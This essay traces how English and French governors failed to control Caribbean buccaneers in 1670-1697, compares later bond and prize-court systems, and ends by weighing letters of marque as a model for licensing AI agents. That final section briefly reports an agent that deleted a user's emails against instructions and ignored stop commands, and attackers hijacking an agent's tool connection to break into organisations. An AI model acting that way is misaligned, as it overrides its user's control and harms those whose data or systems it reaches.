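In April 1677 Jamaica's assembly responded to the French commissions by making it a felony for any English subject belonging to the island to serve a foreign prince without the governor's licence. In July the council offered a pardon to anyone who returned within twelve months, and by 1 August its clerk had counted at least 300 men who had submitted. About 100 of them had come almost directly from sacking the Spanish town of Santa Marta under French colours, which had earned them only £20 a man. Their captains, Barnes and John Coxon, handed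 over the town's bishop, whom they had brought as a prisoner.

The assembly was less keen on enforcement. Earlier in 1677 a Scottish captain, James Browne, had attacked a Dutch slave ship off Cartagena, killed her captain and landed about 150 captive Africans in a remote Jamaican bay. Browne held a French commission from Governor d'Ogeron, who had since died, and some people argued that the governor's death had ended it. Vaughan had Browne tried and condemned. The assembly twice asked for a reprieve. Half an hour after Browne was hanged, an officer arrived with an order from the assembly's speaker to observe a writ of habeas corpus, and Vaughan dissolved the assembly.

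### Coxon's raids and the Jamaican act

Coxon's submission lasted about two years. In the autumn of 1679 he and other pardoned captains plundered the Spanish royal storehouses in the Gulf of Honduras and carried off 500 chests of indigo. They sent word to Jamaica that they would sell the cargo in Rhode Island or a Dutch colony unless they were allowed to land it at Port Royal and pay the customs duty. The new governor, Lord Carlisle, had taken security for good behaviour from some of them before they sailed. He still let them land the indigo and divide it openly, and Haring does not mention anyone forfeiting a bond. Carlisle had reason to be lenient because he expected war with France and had only about 4,000 white men fit to fight.

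A few months later Coxon and five other captains left Jamaica again, saying they had Carlisle's permission to cut logwood. In February 1680 they sacked Portobelo, on the coast of Panama, and each man's share was 100 pieces of eight. They then joined other crews and marched across the isthmus to raid the Pacific.

That May Jamaica's council complained that the governor could do little because he lacked ships to catch the privateers and "plain laws to punish them". Jamaica had sent its law against foreign service to London for approval, and the Privy Council had returned it with amendments. The assembly passed it again in 1681, together with an act against pirates, and both became part of the Jamaica Act of 1683 "for the restraining and punishing of privateers and pirates". By then the planters had turned against the raiders, who drew away servants and debtors and disrupted a profitable private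 trade with the Spaniards. Morgan had turned against them too, and as acting governor in 1681 he captured the crew of a Dutch privateer, most of them English. The King ordered their execution.

The law worked badly because men could leave Jamaica. Haring argues that it did less to reduce buccaneering than to strip the island of its white inhabitants, who took their loot to the Carolinas or New England. In February 1684 the King ordered every American colony to adopt the same statute. Massachusetts passed it but never enforced it. Boston merchants bought the cargo of a French captain who had been robbing Jamaica's fishing sloops, then fitted him out for another cruise. Carolina didn't pass the statute until November 1685 and convicted hardly anybody.

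Governors seem never to have decided whether to punish Coxon or employ him. In 1682 he showed Lynch, who had just returned as governor, a new commission against the Spaniards from Robert Clarke, governor of the Bahamas. The owners of that colony ordered Clarke's arrest because the treaty with Spain forbade such commissions. Lynch nevertheless hired Coxon that autumn to bring the logwood cutters home from Honduras. When his crew plotted to steal the ship and go raiding, Coxon killed one or two of them and forced eleven overboard. A year later he was a pirate again. He surrendered in 1686, escaped, became an outlaw, and surrendered again in 1688.

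### The hunt for La Trompeuse

Jean Hamlin, the worst pirate of Lynch's second term, had no commission to withdraw. His ship, *La Trompeuse*, was a merchant ship belonging to the French king. Her previous captain brought her to Port Royal in June 1682, presenting himself as a Protestant refugee, and the council let him settle without much inquiry. He had in fact stolen the cargo. Two local merchants then hired the ship to fetch logwood, and Hamlin, who was French, seized her with 120 men under him. He then took sixteen or eighteen Jamaican vessels.

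Lynch sent frigates after Hamlin three times between October 1682 and February 1683. He also offered a privateer known as Yankey a pardon, supplies and English nationality if he would hunt Hamlin down, plus £200 for Yankey and Coxon. Hamlin found shelter on the Danish island of St Thomas, whose governor, Adolf Esmit, had once been a privateer himself. Hamlin then crossed to West Africa and took seventeen Dutch and English ships.

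An English naval captain burned *La Trompeuse* in St Thomas harbour at the end of July 1683. Esmit protested that he had already confiscated the ship for the King of Denmark, and then sold Hamlin a sloop to escape in. By June 1684 Hamlin had a ship of 36 guns, which he called *La Nouvelle Trompeuse*. The Danish king replaced Esmit, but the new governor did not reach St Thomas until October and needed an English sloop to help him take possession.

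James II tried again in 1687 with another pardon and a naval squadron under Sir Robert Holmes. The ships stopped the piracy for a time, according to Haring, but within a few years Charleston was full of pirates.

### The French governors, from d'Ogeron to Cussy

France's colony of Saint-Domingue lay in the west of Hispaniola, with Tortuga off its northern coast. Bertrand d'Ogeron, who governed it until his death in 1675, hoped to conquer the Spanish half of the island. The French government gave him no help, so the buccaneers were the only army available to him, and every crew that deserted Jamaica added to his forces. His nephew and successor, Pouançay, continued to rely on them. In 1678 Louis XIV ordered Pouançay to bring 1,200 buccaneers to join a fleet against the Dutch at Curaçao, but the fleet ran onto a reef on the way.

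France made peace with Spain later that year, and Pouançay withdrew the commissions, but he did not dare to punish men who kept raiding. A French memoir of 1677 put the colony's population at between four and five thousand, and by 1684 two or three thousand buccaneers were using it as their base. The buccaneers protected the colony in wartime, and the planters supported them. Jamaica's governors had been cautious in the 1660s for the same reasons, but Pouançay's colony depended on its raiders even more.

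Withdrawing a commission also had little effect while the document stayed in circulation. Haring reports that captains altered the wording to turn three months' permission into three years', and passed commissions from one to another long after the reason for issuing them had passed. In 1680 a captain named Grammont attacked La Guaira, the port of Caracas, using a commission that Pouançay had given him before the peace. Lynch could not tell which French commissions were valid, so he asked London to find out from the French ambassador whether the governors had any authority to issue them. His frigates needed to know this to tell privateers from pirates.

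Even a captain licensed to catch pirates could ignore his commission. Pouançay seems to have sent a Dutch captain, Vanhorn, to hunt *La Trompeuse*. Once out of sight, Vanhorn sailed to Central America, where he joined another Dutchman, Laurens de Graff, and about a thousand men. In May 1683 they showed Spanish colours, landed at night and took Vera Cruz, Mexico's main Atlantic port. They held it for four days, carried off more than a thousand slaves, and shared out 800 pieces of eight a man.

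By then Pouançay was dead. His temporary replacement, Franquesnay, enforced Paris's strict orders to suppress the buccaneers, who were close to open revolt by the spring of 1684. De Graff offered his services to Jamaica. The Privy Council in London had complained for years about French governors taking in English raiders, but it authorised Lynch to offer de Graff a pardon and a home on the island.

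The new governor, Cussy, arrived in April 1684 and reversed course before Lynch could conclude the deal. He welcomed de Graff back with military honours. Grammont and several others asked for commissions against the Spaniards, and Cussy agreed on condition that they persuade the men Franquesnay had driven away to return. He reasoned that the colony needed them while its neighbours were hostile and peace in Europe was uncertain. Spain had already declared war on France in late 1683.

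In August 1684 the two countries concluded the truce of Ratisbon, which was meant to last twenty years and removed that justification. Two royal commissioners reached Saint-Domingue the same month to help Cussy restore discipline. They soon came to agree with him and advised the King to be less severe. Louis refused, so Cussy had to be stricter. Many buccaneers left for the Pacific, where neither the French nor the English could reach them.

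Those who stayed did much as they liked. In the summer of 1685 Grammont and de Graff sailed for Campeche with 1,100 men, though Cussy pleaded with them not to go. They held the town for six weeks and burned it. Charlevoix, an eighteenth-century French historian on whom Haring relies for much of this period, adds that they celebrated their king's feast day with a bonfire of logwood worth 200,000 crowns.

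Cussy then tried promotion, much as Charles II had done with Morgan. In September 1686 he obtained a royal office for Grammont, but Grammont decided to make one last cruise before settling down. He sailed with 180 men and never returned. Promotion worked with de Graff, who became a major and served the colony in its next war.

### Ducasse and the Cartagena expedition

War between England and France in 1689 ended the efforts to stop licensing. Cussy gave the buccaneers new commissions, and English ships suffered badly. Jamaica began commissioning privateers again in January 1692. Spain was now England's ally, and Jamaica itself now faced raids from a neighbouring island. The Spaniards had killed Cussy in battle, and his successor, Ducasse, invaded Jamaica in 1694 with 22 ships and 1,500 men. His men wrecked fifty sugar works and carried off 1,300 enslaved people. Ducasse kept all the captives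 for himself, and many of the buccaneers deserted him and went raiding on their own account.

The last great expedition also broke down over who got what. In 1696 Louis XIV approved a plan by the Baron de Pointis to attack the Spanish mainland with royal ships and private money. Ducasse thought the plan was a mistake and wanted to conquer the Spanish part of Hispaniola instead. He received orders to collect the buccaneers and keep them in port until 15 February 1697. Pointis arrived about two weeks late, and by then the men, who earned nothing while they waited, were threatening to disband.

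Pointis told them that he would command them as a superior, under the same rules as the King's sailors, and they obeyed only because Ducasse persuaded them. Pointis reached Cartagena in April with about 4,000 men. Ducasse had brought 1,100, including 650 buccaneers. The Spanish garrison marched out on 6 May after a siege of about three weeks. Estimates of the plunder run from six million crowns to twenty million pounds sterling, though the upper figure is hard to believe.

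The buccaneers expected the plunder to be divided equally by head, as was their custom, which would have given them about a quarter of it, or 1.5 million crowns on the lowest estimate. Pointis held them to an order he had published before they sailed, which gave them the same terms as the fleet's sailors: a tenth of the first million and a thirtieth of the rest. If he counted in crowns, a prize of six million would yield 100,000 from the first million and about 167,000 from the other five, or about 267,000 in all. He offered the men from Saint-Domingue 40,000.

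Whether Pointis cheated the men from Saint-Domingue depends on what the order meant. If the 267,000 crowns belonged to them alone, he was paying them less than a sixth of what he owed. If the sum was for all the crews together, 40,000 crowns was about the right share per head for 650 buccaneers, but too little for all 1,100 of Ducasse's men. The buccaneers could not check, because Pointis had kept them out of the city while his officers collected the treasure. He had a stronger legal case under the published order than they had under their custom, but Ducasse protested repeatedly on their behalf.

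Pointis, whose men were dying of disease, loaded the plunder and sailed for France. The buccaneers went back to Cartagena and sacked it for four days, extorting several million more from the citizens and churches. About thirty leagues into their voyage home, they met an English and Dutch fleet that was looking for Pointis. The fleet captured the two ships carrying most of the booty and drove two more ashore, while the other five escaped to Saint-Domingue.

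Ducasse complained to the French court and asked to be recalled. Louis made him a knight of the order of St Louis and granted 1.4 million francs to the colonists who had taken part. The money came slowly, and the officials distributing it stole much of it. Haring ends the history of the buccaneers here, although many French raiders returned to raiding under new commissions when the next war began in 1702.

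### Measures and results

| Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 1671 | Lynch revoked Jamaica's commissions and offered pardon, land and naval service | Prince and others came in; Thurston and Diego sold prizes at Tortuga, and Yallahs joined the Spaniards |
| 1672 | Lynch retried Johnson after an acquittal | Johnson died for piracy; the King reproved Lynch and ordered the dismissal of those who had acquitted him |
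| October 1672 | London let Jamaica tolerate logwood cutting | Some former privateers found work; Spain licensed raiders against them |
| 1675–1677 | Vaughan banned foreign commissions by proclamation, and the assembly then made foreign service a felony | At least 300 men submitted by August 1677; some were raiding again by 1679 |
| 1679 | Carlisle took security from captains before they sailed | They robbed the Spaniards in Honduras, and he let them land the goods |
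| 1681–1684 | Jamaica passed its act against privateers and pirates, and the King ordered the other colonies to copy it | Raiders moved to Carolina and New England, which barely enforced it |
| 1682–1683 | The English navy hunted *La Trompeuse* | A naval captain burned the ship; Hamlin escaped and found another |
| After the peace of 1678 | Pouançay withdrew French commissions | Captains used old or altered papers |
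| 1683–1684 | Franquesnay enforced orders from Paris to suppress the buccaneers | They came close to revolt, and de Graff offered himself to Jamaica |
| 1684 | Cussy issued commissions again, then had to tighten control after the truce of Ratisbon | Men returned at first; many later left for the Pacific, and others burned Campeche in 1685 |
| 1686 | Cussy obtained royal posts for Grammont and de Graff | Grammont disappeared on a last cruise; de Graff served in the next war |
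| 1687 | James II offered a pardon and sent a squadron | Piracy fell for a time and revived in the early 1690s |
| 1697 | Pointis put the buccaneers on naval terms at Cartagena | They rejected their share and sacked the city again |

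## Why the licensors lost control

By 1697 English and French governors had tried pardons, trials, naval patrols and promotions, and none had worked for long. Historians offer three main explanations. The governors may have been too weak to restrain the raiders, or may have earned too much from raiding to want it to end. Or the raiders may not have depended on any one governor, because they owned their ships and could get a commission elsewhere or sail without one.

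### Few warships and friendly juries

If weakness was the cause, governors should have failed even when they tried hard. Sir Thomas Lynch's first years in Jamaica fit that explanation well. The Crown allowed him two small frigates, while the island had had at least 1,500 private seamen in 1664, and he lost one of the frigates in 1672 when it took Morgan to England. Coakley describes how Lynch used privateers to catch other privateers. He pardoned Captain Morris, who was in prison for piracy, and sent him out with a frigate to hunt Captain Johnson. He also told the governor of Havana that four private ships with about 500 men were looking for pirates off southern Cuba.

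Orders from London were vague as well as slow. In 1663, after raids from Jamaica on Cuba and Mexico, Charles II told the island's deputy governor to stop "such undertakings as have lately been set on foot". He did not define these undertakings. People in Jamaica were unsure whether he had cancelled the existing commissions or only forbidden wilder raids, and the privateers kept bringing in prizes.

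English juries were acquitting sea robbers long before a Jamaican jury acquitted Johnson in 1672. Hanna's *Pirate Nests and the Rise of the British Empire, 1570-1740* (2015) traces the often open support that port communities gave sea raiders. According to *The Pirate as Conquistador*, a Stanford Humanities Center essay on Hanna's book, juries in Devon and Cornwall regularly freed sea robbers under the Tudors, when the coastal towns were handling the stolen goods.

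Robert Ritchie's *Captain Kidd and the War against the Pirates* (1986) also supports this explanation. As Coakley summarises it, the English empire was loosely held together in the late seventeenth century but had tightened by 1701, when William Kidd, a former privateer, was hanged for acts that might once have earned him praise. Mabee's *Pirates, Privateers and the Political Economy of Private Violence* (2009) cites Lauren Benton's argument that the actions of pirates and privateers helped to shape the law of the sea. If she is right, governors were also trying to enforce laws that were still being developed.

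But governors with few ships could do a lot to control privateers when they wanted to. In 1665 Jamaica caught at least 26 men for raiding under a previous governor's commissions. Sir Thomas Modyford condemned about fourteen of them early that year, then pardoned most of the fourteen. Morgan came back when Modyford sent for him in August 1670. A year later Lynch arrested Modyford. London had ordered a frigate's captain to help if the soldiers or seamen rebelled, but neither did.

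### Port Royal's income from plunder

If licensors lost control because governors profited from plunder, control should have been loose while plunder paid well and tightened when something else paid better. Coakley, who treats the raids as the colony's own policy, holds a version of this view, and the evidence from Modyford's years strongly supports it.

Modyford admitted to only about £400 in fees for commissions, but according to Coakley he also kept the tenths and fifteenths of Spanish prizes, in the King's name. His brother James, who ruled on captures as judge of the Admiralty court, took a commission on the sale of prize goods. After Morgan's raid on the Spanish port of Portobelo in 1668, James also hoped to profit from buying the loot. He begged a creditor for ready money, writing that with cash he could have bought almost as much plundered gold as he liked at 40 shillings an ounce.

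The sums were large for a new colony. Coakley gives estimates of 50,000 pieces of eight for Morgan's raid on Puerto Príncipe in Cuba, 215,000 for Portobelo and 250,000 for Maracaibo. A piece of eight was worth four shillings in Jamaica in 1669, so these come to £10,000, £43,000 and £50,000. (Coakley puts Portobelo at about £71,500, but he counts twelve shillings to the pound instead of twenty.) With Morgan's own figure of £30,000 for Panama, the four raids brought in about £133,000 between 1668 and 1671, on which the tenths and fifteenths would have been about £22,000. These totals are rough, because some of the estimates rest on Exquemelin, who exaggerated, and the crews may have hidden part of what they took.

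Much of the money ended up in land. The economic historian Nuala Zahedieh, whom Coakley quotes, argues that plunder and illegal trade gave Jamaica's planters much of their starting capital. A sugar estate took several seasons to become profitable, and the island had few other ways to raise money. The raiders also supplied labour, bringing in at least 1,500 captive Africans during Modyford's government, while slave ships landed about 5,500. Modyford was well placed to benefit, since he owned 400 slaves by 1670 and he and his son had acquired more than 9,000 acres.

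Edward D'Oyley, a former governor, took the opposite view in the early 1660s. He claimed that raids on Cuba and Campeche had left planters so short of workers that they burned their canes, and that sailors' winnings benefited only the alehouses. He hated Christopher Myngs, the naval officer who had led those raids, and wanted to please the new king, so he had reasons to exaggerate. Alehouses were also a large part of Port Royal, so money spent in them benefited much of the town.

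The Crown did not firmly oppose raiding either. Myngs had sailed in one of the King's ships. When Jamaican privateers took Providence Island from Spain in 1666, during peacetime, Charles II appointed a governor to hold it. Because he accepted the gains of an unauthorised war, he could hardly expect his governors to take his orders against raiding very seriously.

Plunder could not keep growing, because it was limited by the size of the Spanish economy. It reached that limit in about 1670, and planting and trade soon overtook it in value. Some of that trade was smuggling. Zahedieh (2018), in *Defying mercantilism*, cites estimates that Jamaica's contraband business in the late seventeenth century was worth more than the trade in its own produce. The best customers were the Spaniards, who had silver and wanted slaves and manufactured goods. Lynch arranged to sell the governor of Cartagena between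 400 and 500 of the black men and women whom Morgan's men had seized at Panama, for 80 pieces of eight each. Some of them had been living free in Jamaica. Lynch hunted raiders partly to protect this kind of trade.

Sugar eventually far exceeded both. Whitaker (2020), in *The Economic and Military Impact of Privateers and Pirates on Britain's Rise*, reports that Jamaica's sugar exports to England averaged £201,400 a year between 1698 and 1700. That is about six times the yearly average from Morgan's four raids. The Stanford Humanities Center's essay describes the same change in other ports, where communities turned against raiders when lawful trade offered them more, as the North Atlantic fisheries did for Devon and Cornwall. Mabee similarly argues that the British state tolerated piracy until it began to hurt Britain's own trade.

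The timing does not fit this explanation well. Lynch stopped licensing raids in 1671, years before the new economy could employ the men. Blight ruined the cocoa crop that year, fewer than 2,000 slaves arrived during his four years in office, and sugar became a staple only in the 1680s. Smuggling was also dangerous. In 1681 Jamaica's governor reported that the Spaniards had taken twelve of the island's vessels in nine months and were holding 300 to 400 Englishmen. Port Royal was still the privateering capital of the Caribbean in 1689. The profits of plunder explain why Modyford did not try very hard to control the privateers, but Lynch did try and had little more success.

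### Commissions from somewhere else

Much of what happened after 1671 suggests that withdrawing the raiders' commissions moved the raiding without ending it, as we would expect if they did not depend on one licensor. English crews took French commissions at Tortuga, and some raiders worked for Spain. In 1673 the governor of Havana hired an Irishman, Philip Fitz-Gerald, to capture English sailors in the Gulf of Mexico. Fitz-Gerald exceeded his commission by killing many of them, so the governor had the same trouble controlling him that English governors had with their captains.

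Whitaker traces the raiders' later moves to New York, where merchants and politicians would pay for their services, and to Madagascar, where they could attack Indian shipping. In the 1690s the pirate Henry Every took gold, silver and jewels worth between £155,000 and £180,000 from a Mughal fleet carrying pilgrims home from Mecca. This single raid brought in nearly as much as Jamaica earned from a year's sugar, so a Caribbean governor's offer of 35 acres could not compete with it.

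Janice Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) is the best-known general argument of this kind. As *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005) summarizes it, states liked privateers because they needed no government money up front, but then found that many of them turned pirate when a war ended. The states responded by giving up commissions and later tried to eliminate piracy. Mabee objects that Thomson separates the state from private business too sharply for a period in which kings, ministers and merchants shared the same ventures. The criticism is fair for Jamaica, where the Modyford brothers both governed the island and invested in its raids. But it does not answer her point that a state could stop issuing commissions much more easily than it could stop the men from raiding.

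Still, most raiders were less rootless than they seem in popular histories. Coakley rejects the idea, which he attributes to Jon Latimer's *Buccaneers of the Caribbean* (2009), that they formed a group loyal to no nation. Many of Morgan's men lived in Port Royal, and on the way to Panama they recaptured Providence Island for England. They also needed a harbour to repair their ships and sell their plunder. Modyford had reason to exaggerate the danger from Tortuga, which was one of his best arguments for continuing to issue commissions.

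The relative importance of the three explanations changed over time. Until 1671, the interests of the governor, the port and sometimes the King explain most of the failure, since Modyford could enforce his orders when it suited him. After 1671, Jamaica's governors were usually trying to stop the raids, and the raiders' freedom to leave mattered more. Weak courts and a tiny navy meant they could leave with little risk. Saint-Domingue's governors faced both problems, because they needed the raiders for defence and would lose them if the governors were strict. The raiders needed a port that would buy their plunder, and for most of the century they could always find another one.

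### British privateering after 1689

English governments had done no better at controlling privateers in Europe a century earlier. Under Elizabeth I, according to Morley, nobody knew how many commissions were in circulation or who held them, and neutral governments complained constantly. The Privy Council often overturned the rulings of the Admiralty judge, Julius Caesar. The Lord High Admiral took a share of every prize and often invested in the voyages. In March 1603 he asked Caesar to block a claim to some captured gold coins, explaining that he had received them himself and would have to repay them.

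The reforms came in stages, mostly during the wars with France. In 1689 the Crown allowed captors to take their prizes to the nearest Admiralty court, and in 1697 it set up vice-admiralty courts across the American and Caribbean colonies, with judges instead of local juries. When war broke out again in 1702, London permanently gave these courts responsibility for prize cases. An Act of 1708 for encouraging trade to America ended central control over the condemnation of prizes and abolished the Queen's share of the proceeds. A captor now had a court nearby and kept more of the money if he used it, so he had less reason to sell his prize quietly in another port. He also stood to lose his bond if he broke his instructions.

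The Admiralty could now also limit the number of privateers. In 1706 it refused a commission to the *Charles* because seamen were scarce and the navy needed them. Morley finds that colonial privateers in the war of 1702–1713 captured hundreds of enemy vessels, worth hundreds of thousands of pounds, and that many of the richest and most respected colonists invested in privateering. These investors had estates and reputations in the colonies, so it was much harder for them to disappear than it had been for Captain Coxon.

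Better rules were only part of the change. An earthquake destroyed much of Port Royal in 1692 and scattered the remaining raiders. Coakley adds that English naval commanders took over much of the fighting in the Caribbean during the 1690s, leaving Jamaica's leaders less able to wage their own wars. Donoghue (2017), reviewing *Pirate Nests and the Rise of the British Empire, 1570–1740*, attributes the end of piracy to a "regulatory revolution" that turned wayward colonies into a profitable commercial empire. But the courts, the navy and the sugar trade all grew in the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much the regulations alone contributed to ending piracy.

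### American privateers in 1812

The American system of 1812 shows more clearly how the rules worked. The United States had only eight seaworthy warships when it declared war on Britain on 18 June. Congress set out the rules for privateers eight days later. Baltimore investors had a commission for their ship, the *Comet*, by 29 June, and the ship took its first prize on 26 July.

According to *Privateers! Their History and Future* (Tabarrok and Nowrasteh, 2015), privateer owners gave a bond of $5,000 for a ship with fewer than 150 men and $10,000 for a larger crew. Each bond needed at least two sureties, people who promised to pay if the owners did not, and they could have no financial interest in the ship. A typical privateer cost about $25,000 to fit out, and a court could sell the ship to pay damages. The owners of a small privateer could therefore lose both the ship and the bond, about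 six times the value of the bond alone. By contrast, Modyford's instructions in 1670 did not mention a bond from Morgan.

The commission was also worth more to its holder than it had been in the Caribbean. Without one, a captain could not lawfully sell a prize, and if the British caught him they could treat him as a pirate instead of a prisoner of war. Taxes, duties and auctioneers' charges typically took half the value of a prize, but the remainder was enough to keep crews interested. When the *Comet* captured the British ship *Hopewell*, an able seaman's two shares paid him $210.78, or about seven months' wages, and the captain's sixteen paid $1,686.24.

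American judges were prepared to rule against American captors. They rejected the first two prizes of the war because the captains of the captured ships had had no chance to learn that it had begun. The court could also make a privateer's owners compensate the victim of a seizure made without good cause. Jamaica's Admiralty court under James Modyford was very different.

### Neutral ships and the peace of 1713

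The later systems may not have worked as well as this suggests. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh favour private military forces and discuss reviving similar institutions, and the American war lasted only about two and a half years. Many captures also never came before a prize court, so the courts could do little about them. A privateer far from a friendly port could release a ship in return for a promise of ransom. The captain of the *Comet* did this at least four times, for $5,000 each, and often held a hostage to secure payment.

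Neutral shipowners and merchants, such as the Dutch and Danes, had the most to fear from a court that favored the captors. Morley thinks that the colonial vice-admiralty judges seldom gave unjust verdicts, but he also says that colonists "were rarely disappointed in obtaining the decisions they sought". Several colonies fought the courts' powers for years, and Connecticut had some success in limiting them.

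Piracy surged after Britain made peace with France and Spain in 1713, which fits Thomson's argument. Mabee, drawing on the historian Marcus Rediker, disputes the connection. Most of the new pirates had last worked on merchant ships, and he explains their choice by falling wages, a slump in shipping and harsher discipline. This is good evidence that privateers did not simply carry on robbing after their commissions ran out. But sailors moved constantly between merchant ships, the navy and privateers, so a man who joined the pirates from a merchant ship could easily have served on a privateer during the war. The peace also put many seamen out of work at once, which probably helped push wages down. The bonds and courts applied to captains and owners during the war and did nothing for the crews afterwards.

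The new courts and the change in colonial opinion were not enough to end piracy. *Suppressing Piracy in the Early Eighteenth Century* questions the usual story, in which a newly united British state made war on the pirates and the colonists turned against them. Even where the colonists had changed sides, somebody still had to catch the pirates at sea, and colonial officials did much of this work themselves, with sloops and other small vessels.

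The United States had similar trouble with men who changed employers. Whitaker notes that when Spain's American colonies rebelled in the early nineteenth century, privateers operated from the United States in support of the rebels, working for businessmen, officials and landowners. Even with good prize courts, other governments and supporters of other causes still wanted private warships.

### The Declaration of Paris

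Seven powers, including Britain, France and Russia, agreed to abolish privateering in the Declaration of Paris in April 1856, at the end of the Crimean War. They said they were acting because uncertainty about the law of war at sea caused disputes between neutral and warring states. The other articles protected most neutral trade and made naval blockades binding only if they were effective.

Tabarrok and Nowrasteh identify a deeper cause. Governments had used privateers because they could not afford large navies in peacetime, but by the nineteenth century they could collect enough tax to pay for them. Warships had also become more specialised, so an owner could no longer turn a merchant ship into a useful fighting vessel by adding a few guns and men. And the interests of the privateer and the state had never quite matched. For instance, a privateer who ransomed a captured ship was paid well,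 but the ship stayed in the enemy's service.

Mabee puts more weight on trade, arguing that privateering suited a time when each empire tried to seize the others' commerce, and made less sense once merchants wanted to trade across imperial borders under naval protection. Thomson's explanation, that states gave up privateering because they could not control it, fits the seventeenth-century Caribbean better than it fits the American privateers of 1812. Governments needed privateers much less by 1856, even though they could control them better than Modyford or Lynch could.

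The United States refused to sign. William Marcy, the Secretary of State, argued that powerful navies and large standing armies were "detrimental to national prosperity and dangerous to civil liberty". He said that a country that chose to keep a small navy in peacetime could not give up the right to license private ships in war. The American Constitution still gives Congress the power to grant letters of marque.

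## The case for licensing AI agents on this model

People who want to copy the letter of marque usually mean the American version of 1812, with its bonds and prize courts, rather than the one Modyford gave Morgan. *Letters of Marque for AI Agents*, an April 2026 essay by Vibe Agent Making, makes the most direct case for applying letters of marque to AI. It compares the owner of a Baltimore privateer to a start-up that deploys an AI agent, because both sought permission to do something dangerous.

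### Five parts of a licence

The essay divides the old licence into identity, scope, accountability, review and revocation. The licence named the owner, described his ship and specified the enemy he could attack. A bond provided accountability, a prize court reviewed captures, and the government could revoke the commission of a captain who misbehaved.

These five parts depend on each other, which is a good reason to want all of them. A limit on targets does little if the captain loses nothing by ignoring it, and a bond is useless unless somebody can decide whether he has broken the terms.

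Two of the essay's examples show why such licensing might appeal to people who run AI agents. Early in 2026 a researcher asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions. The agent instead began deleting messages and ignored stop commands sent from a phone. In 2025 attackers hijacked a chat agent's connection to other software and used it to break into more than 700 organisations, much as a pirate might use a stolen commission.

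The essay's publisher has a commercial interest in the argument. The essay calls the prize court the most important part of the system, names the audit trail as its equivalent for AI agents, and then advertises the publisher's own audit-log software. Its history is also thin. It describes owners posting American bonds in the spring of 1812, before Congress had declared war or passed the rules, and it mentions Morgan only once, in passing. Its claim that the system "solved this problem for centuries" is hard to reconcile with licensors' loss of control in the Caribbean.

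But Jamaica can also support the argument, because Governor Modyford's trouble may have come from the parts of the licensing system that were missing there. Morgan's instructions mentioned no bond, his commission had no expiry date, and the judge who ruled on captures was Modyford's brother. American owners in 1812 had to post bonds and persuade judges, who sometimes ruled against them.

### A signed delegation

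The essay argues that AI researchers are reinventing the letter of marque. Its main evidence is *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), a technical proposal that does not mention privateers. The proposal is meant to let a website check that a visitor is an AI agent, whom it acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do.

Their scheme extends two standards that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to their account at another, so a calendar service can read their itinerary from an airline, for example. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the person is.

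The user first signs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a token (a small, digitally signed file) confirming the user's identity. The user then registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and, if the user wants, a description of what it can and cannot do. Finally, the user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It sets out the agent's permissions, when they expire and where to check whether the user has revoked them. It can also give an address for records of the agent's actions. When the agent tries to buy something, the shop checks all this before accepting the order.

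The delegation token corresponds to the letter of marque, and the agent's token to the description of the ship. The essay matches the user's token to the shipowner's identity, but the user also signs the delegation and so acts as the governor too. Combining these roles caused trouble in Jamaica, where the men who issued commissions also profited from them.

The scheme shows much more reliably than paper whether a licence is genuine. Lynch could not tell which French commissions were valid, because captains altered them and passed them around. The American rebels relied on local officials too. In 1776 their Congress sent blank commissions to the colonies to distribute to shipowners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 1)* (2025). A delegation token names one agent, and changing its expiry date invalidates the signature. But a signature does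 not show that the signer had the right to grant the permission. Coxon's commission from the governor of the Bahamas was presumably genuine, but the treaty with Spain still forbade it.

South and colleagues also have a good answer to vague instructions. They distinguish limits on resources, such as files and websites, from limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report. They would enforce the resource limits with ordinary software, because an AI model can misread written instructions, and an attacker can trick it into ignoring them. For example, a user might write that an agent may work on a project's folders but not on the financial ones. An AI model turns this into a list of permitted folders, which the user corrects. The agent then cannot open any other folder, even if somebody deceives it. Morgan's commission, by contrast, left him to judge which places he could attack.

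The weak points are mostly in human review. People may miss an error in a long list, and if the agent keeps asking for approval, they start approving requests without reading them. Some limits also work only if an outside company, such as the shop, enforces them.

The scheme covers identity, scope, revocation and records, but it has no bond and no court. Under letters of marque, the bond cost a captain money and the court gave his victim a hearing. The essay therefore overstates its case when it presents the proposal as a rediscovery of the same design.

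### Work since 2025

South later prepared a report for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, with Nagabhushanaradhya and other colleagues. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists open problems, including agents that pass work to other agents and agents that act for several users at once. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab presents the original proposal as part of Loyal Agents, its joint project with Consumer Reports.

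Developers have adopted some of the underlying standards. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools, now uses a newer version of OAuth, according to *AIP* (2026). Permission is harder to verify when one agent hands work to another, because a shop then needs to trace the chain of authority back to a person. In April 2026, *AI Identity* (2026) found no widely deployed token that carried a verifiable record of the whole chain.

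Researchers have designed systems that do more. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November survey (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), describes tokens that an agent can narrow but not widen when it passes them on, so no helper has more authority than the agent that engaged it. Another system, Bounded Agents, keeps a running budget and a history of actions, and can refuse a step that would be harmless on its own but is prohibited in combination with others. Morgan had to police his captains himself, and by the time his fleet broke up at Chagres he no longer had the force to do it.

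### The economists' defence of privateering

Economists who study privateering make the case for adding a bond and a court. They argue that the American and later British rules made it profitable for captains to do what the state wanted. A captain who robbed a neutral ship put his owners' bond at risk and gained little, because he could not lawfully sell the ship until a court had condemned it. The crew's shares gave them a reason to keep looking for lawful prizes.

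Governments could adjust payments when a captain's interests differed from theirs. American privateers often released prisoners because they were expensive to feed, but those sailors could serve Britain again. Congress raised its bounty for each prisoner from $20 in 1812 to $100 in 1814, according to Tabarrok and Nowrasteh. Privateers also preferred capturing ships to sinking them, so in March 1813 Congress offered them half the value of any armed British vessel they destroyed.

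Leeson and Nowrasteh describe in *Was Privateering Plunder Efficient?* how prize courts matched the penalty to the fault. If a captain had made an honest mistake about a ship's nationality, he had to release it and got nothing. If he had been careless, the owners of his own ship could also owe damages. They could lose the bond and the commission for deliberate or repeated wrongful captures. Since captured sailors testified in court, the captain also had a reason to treat them well.

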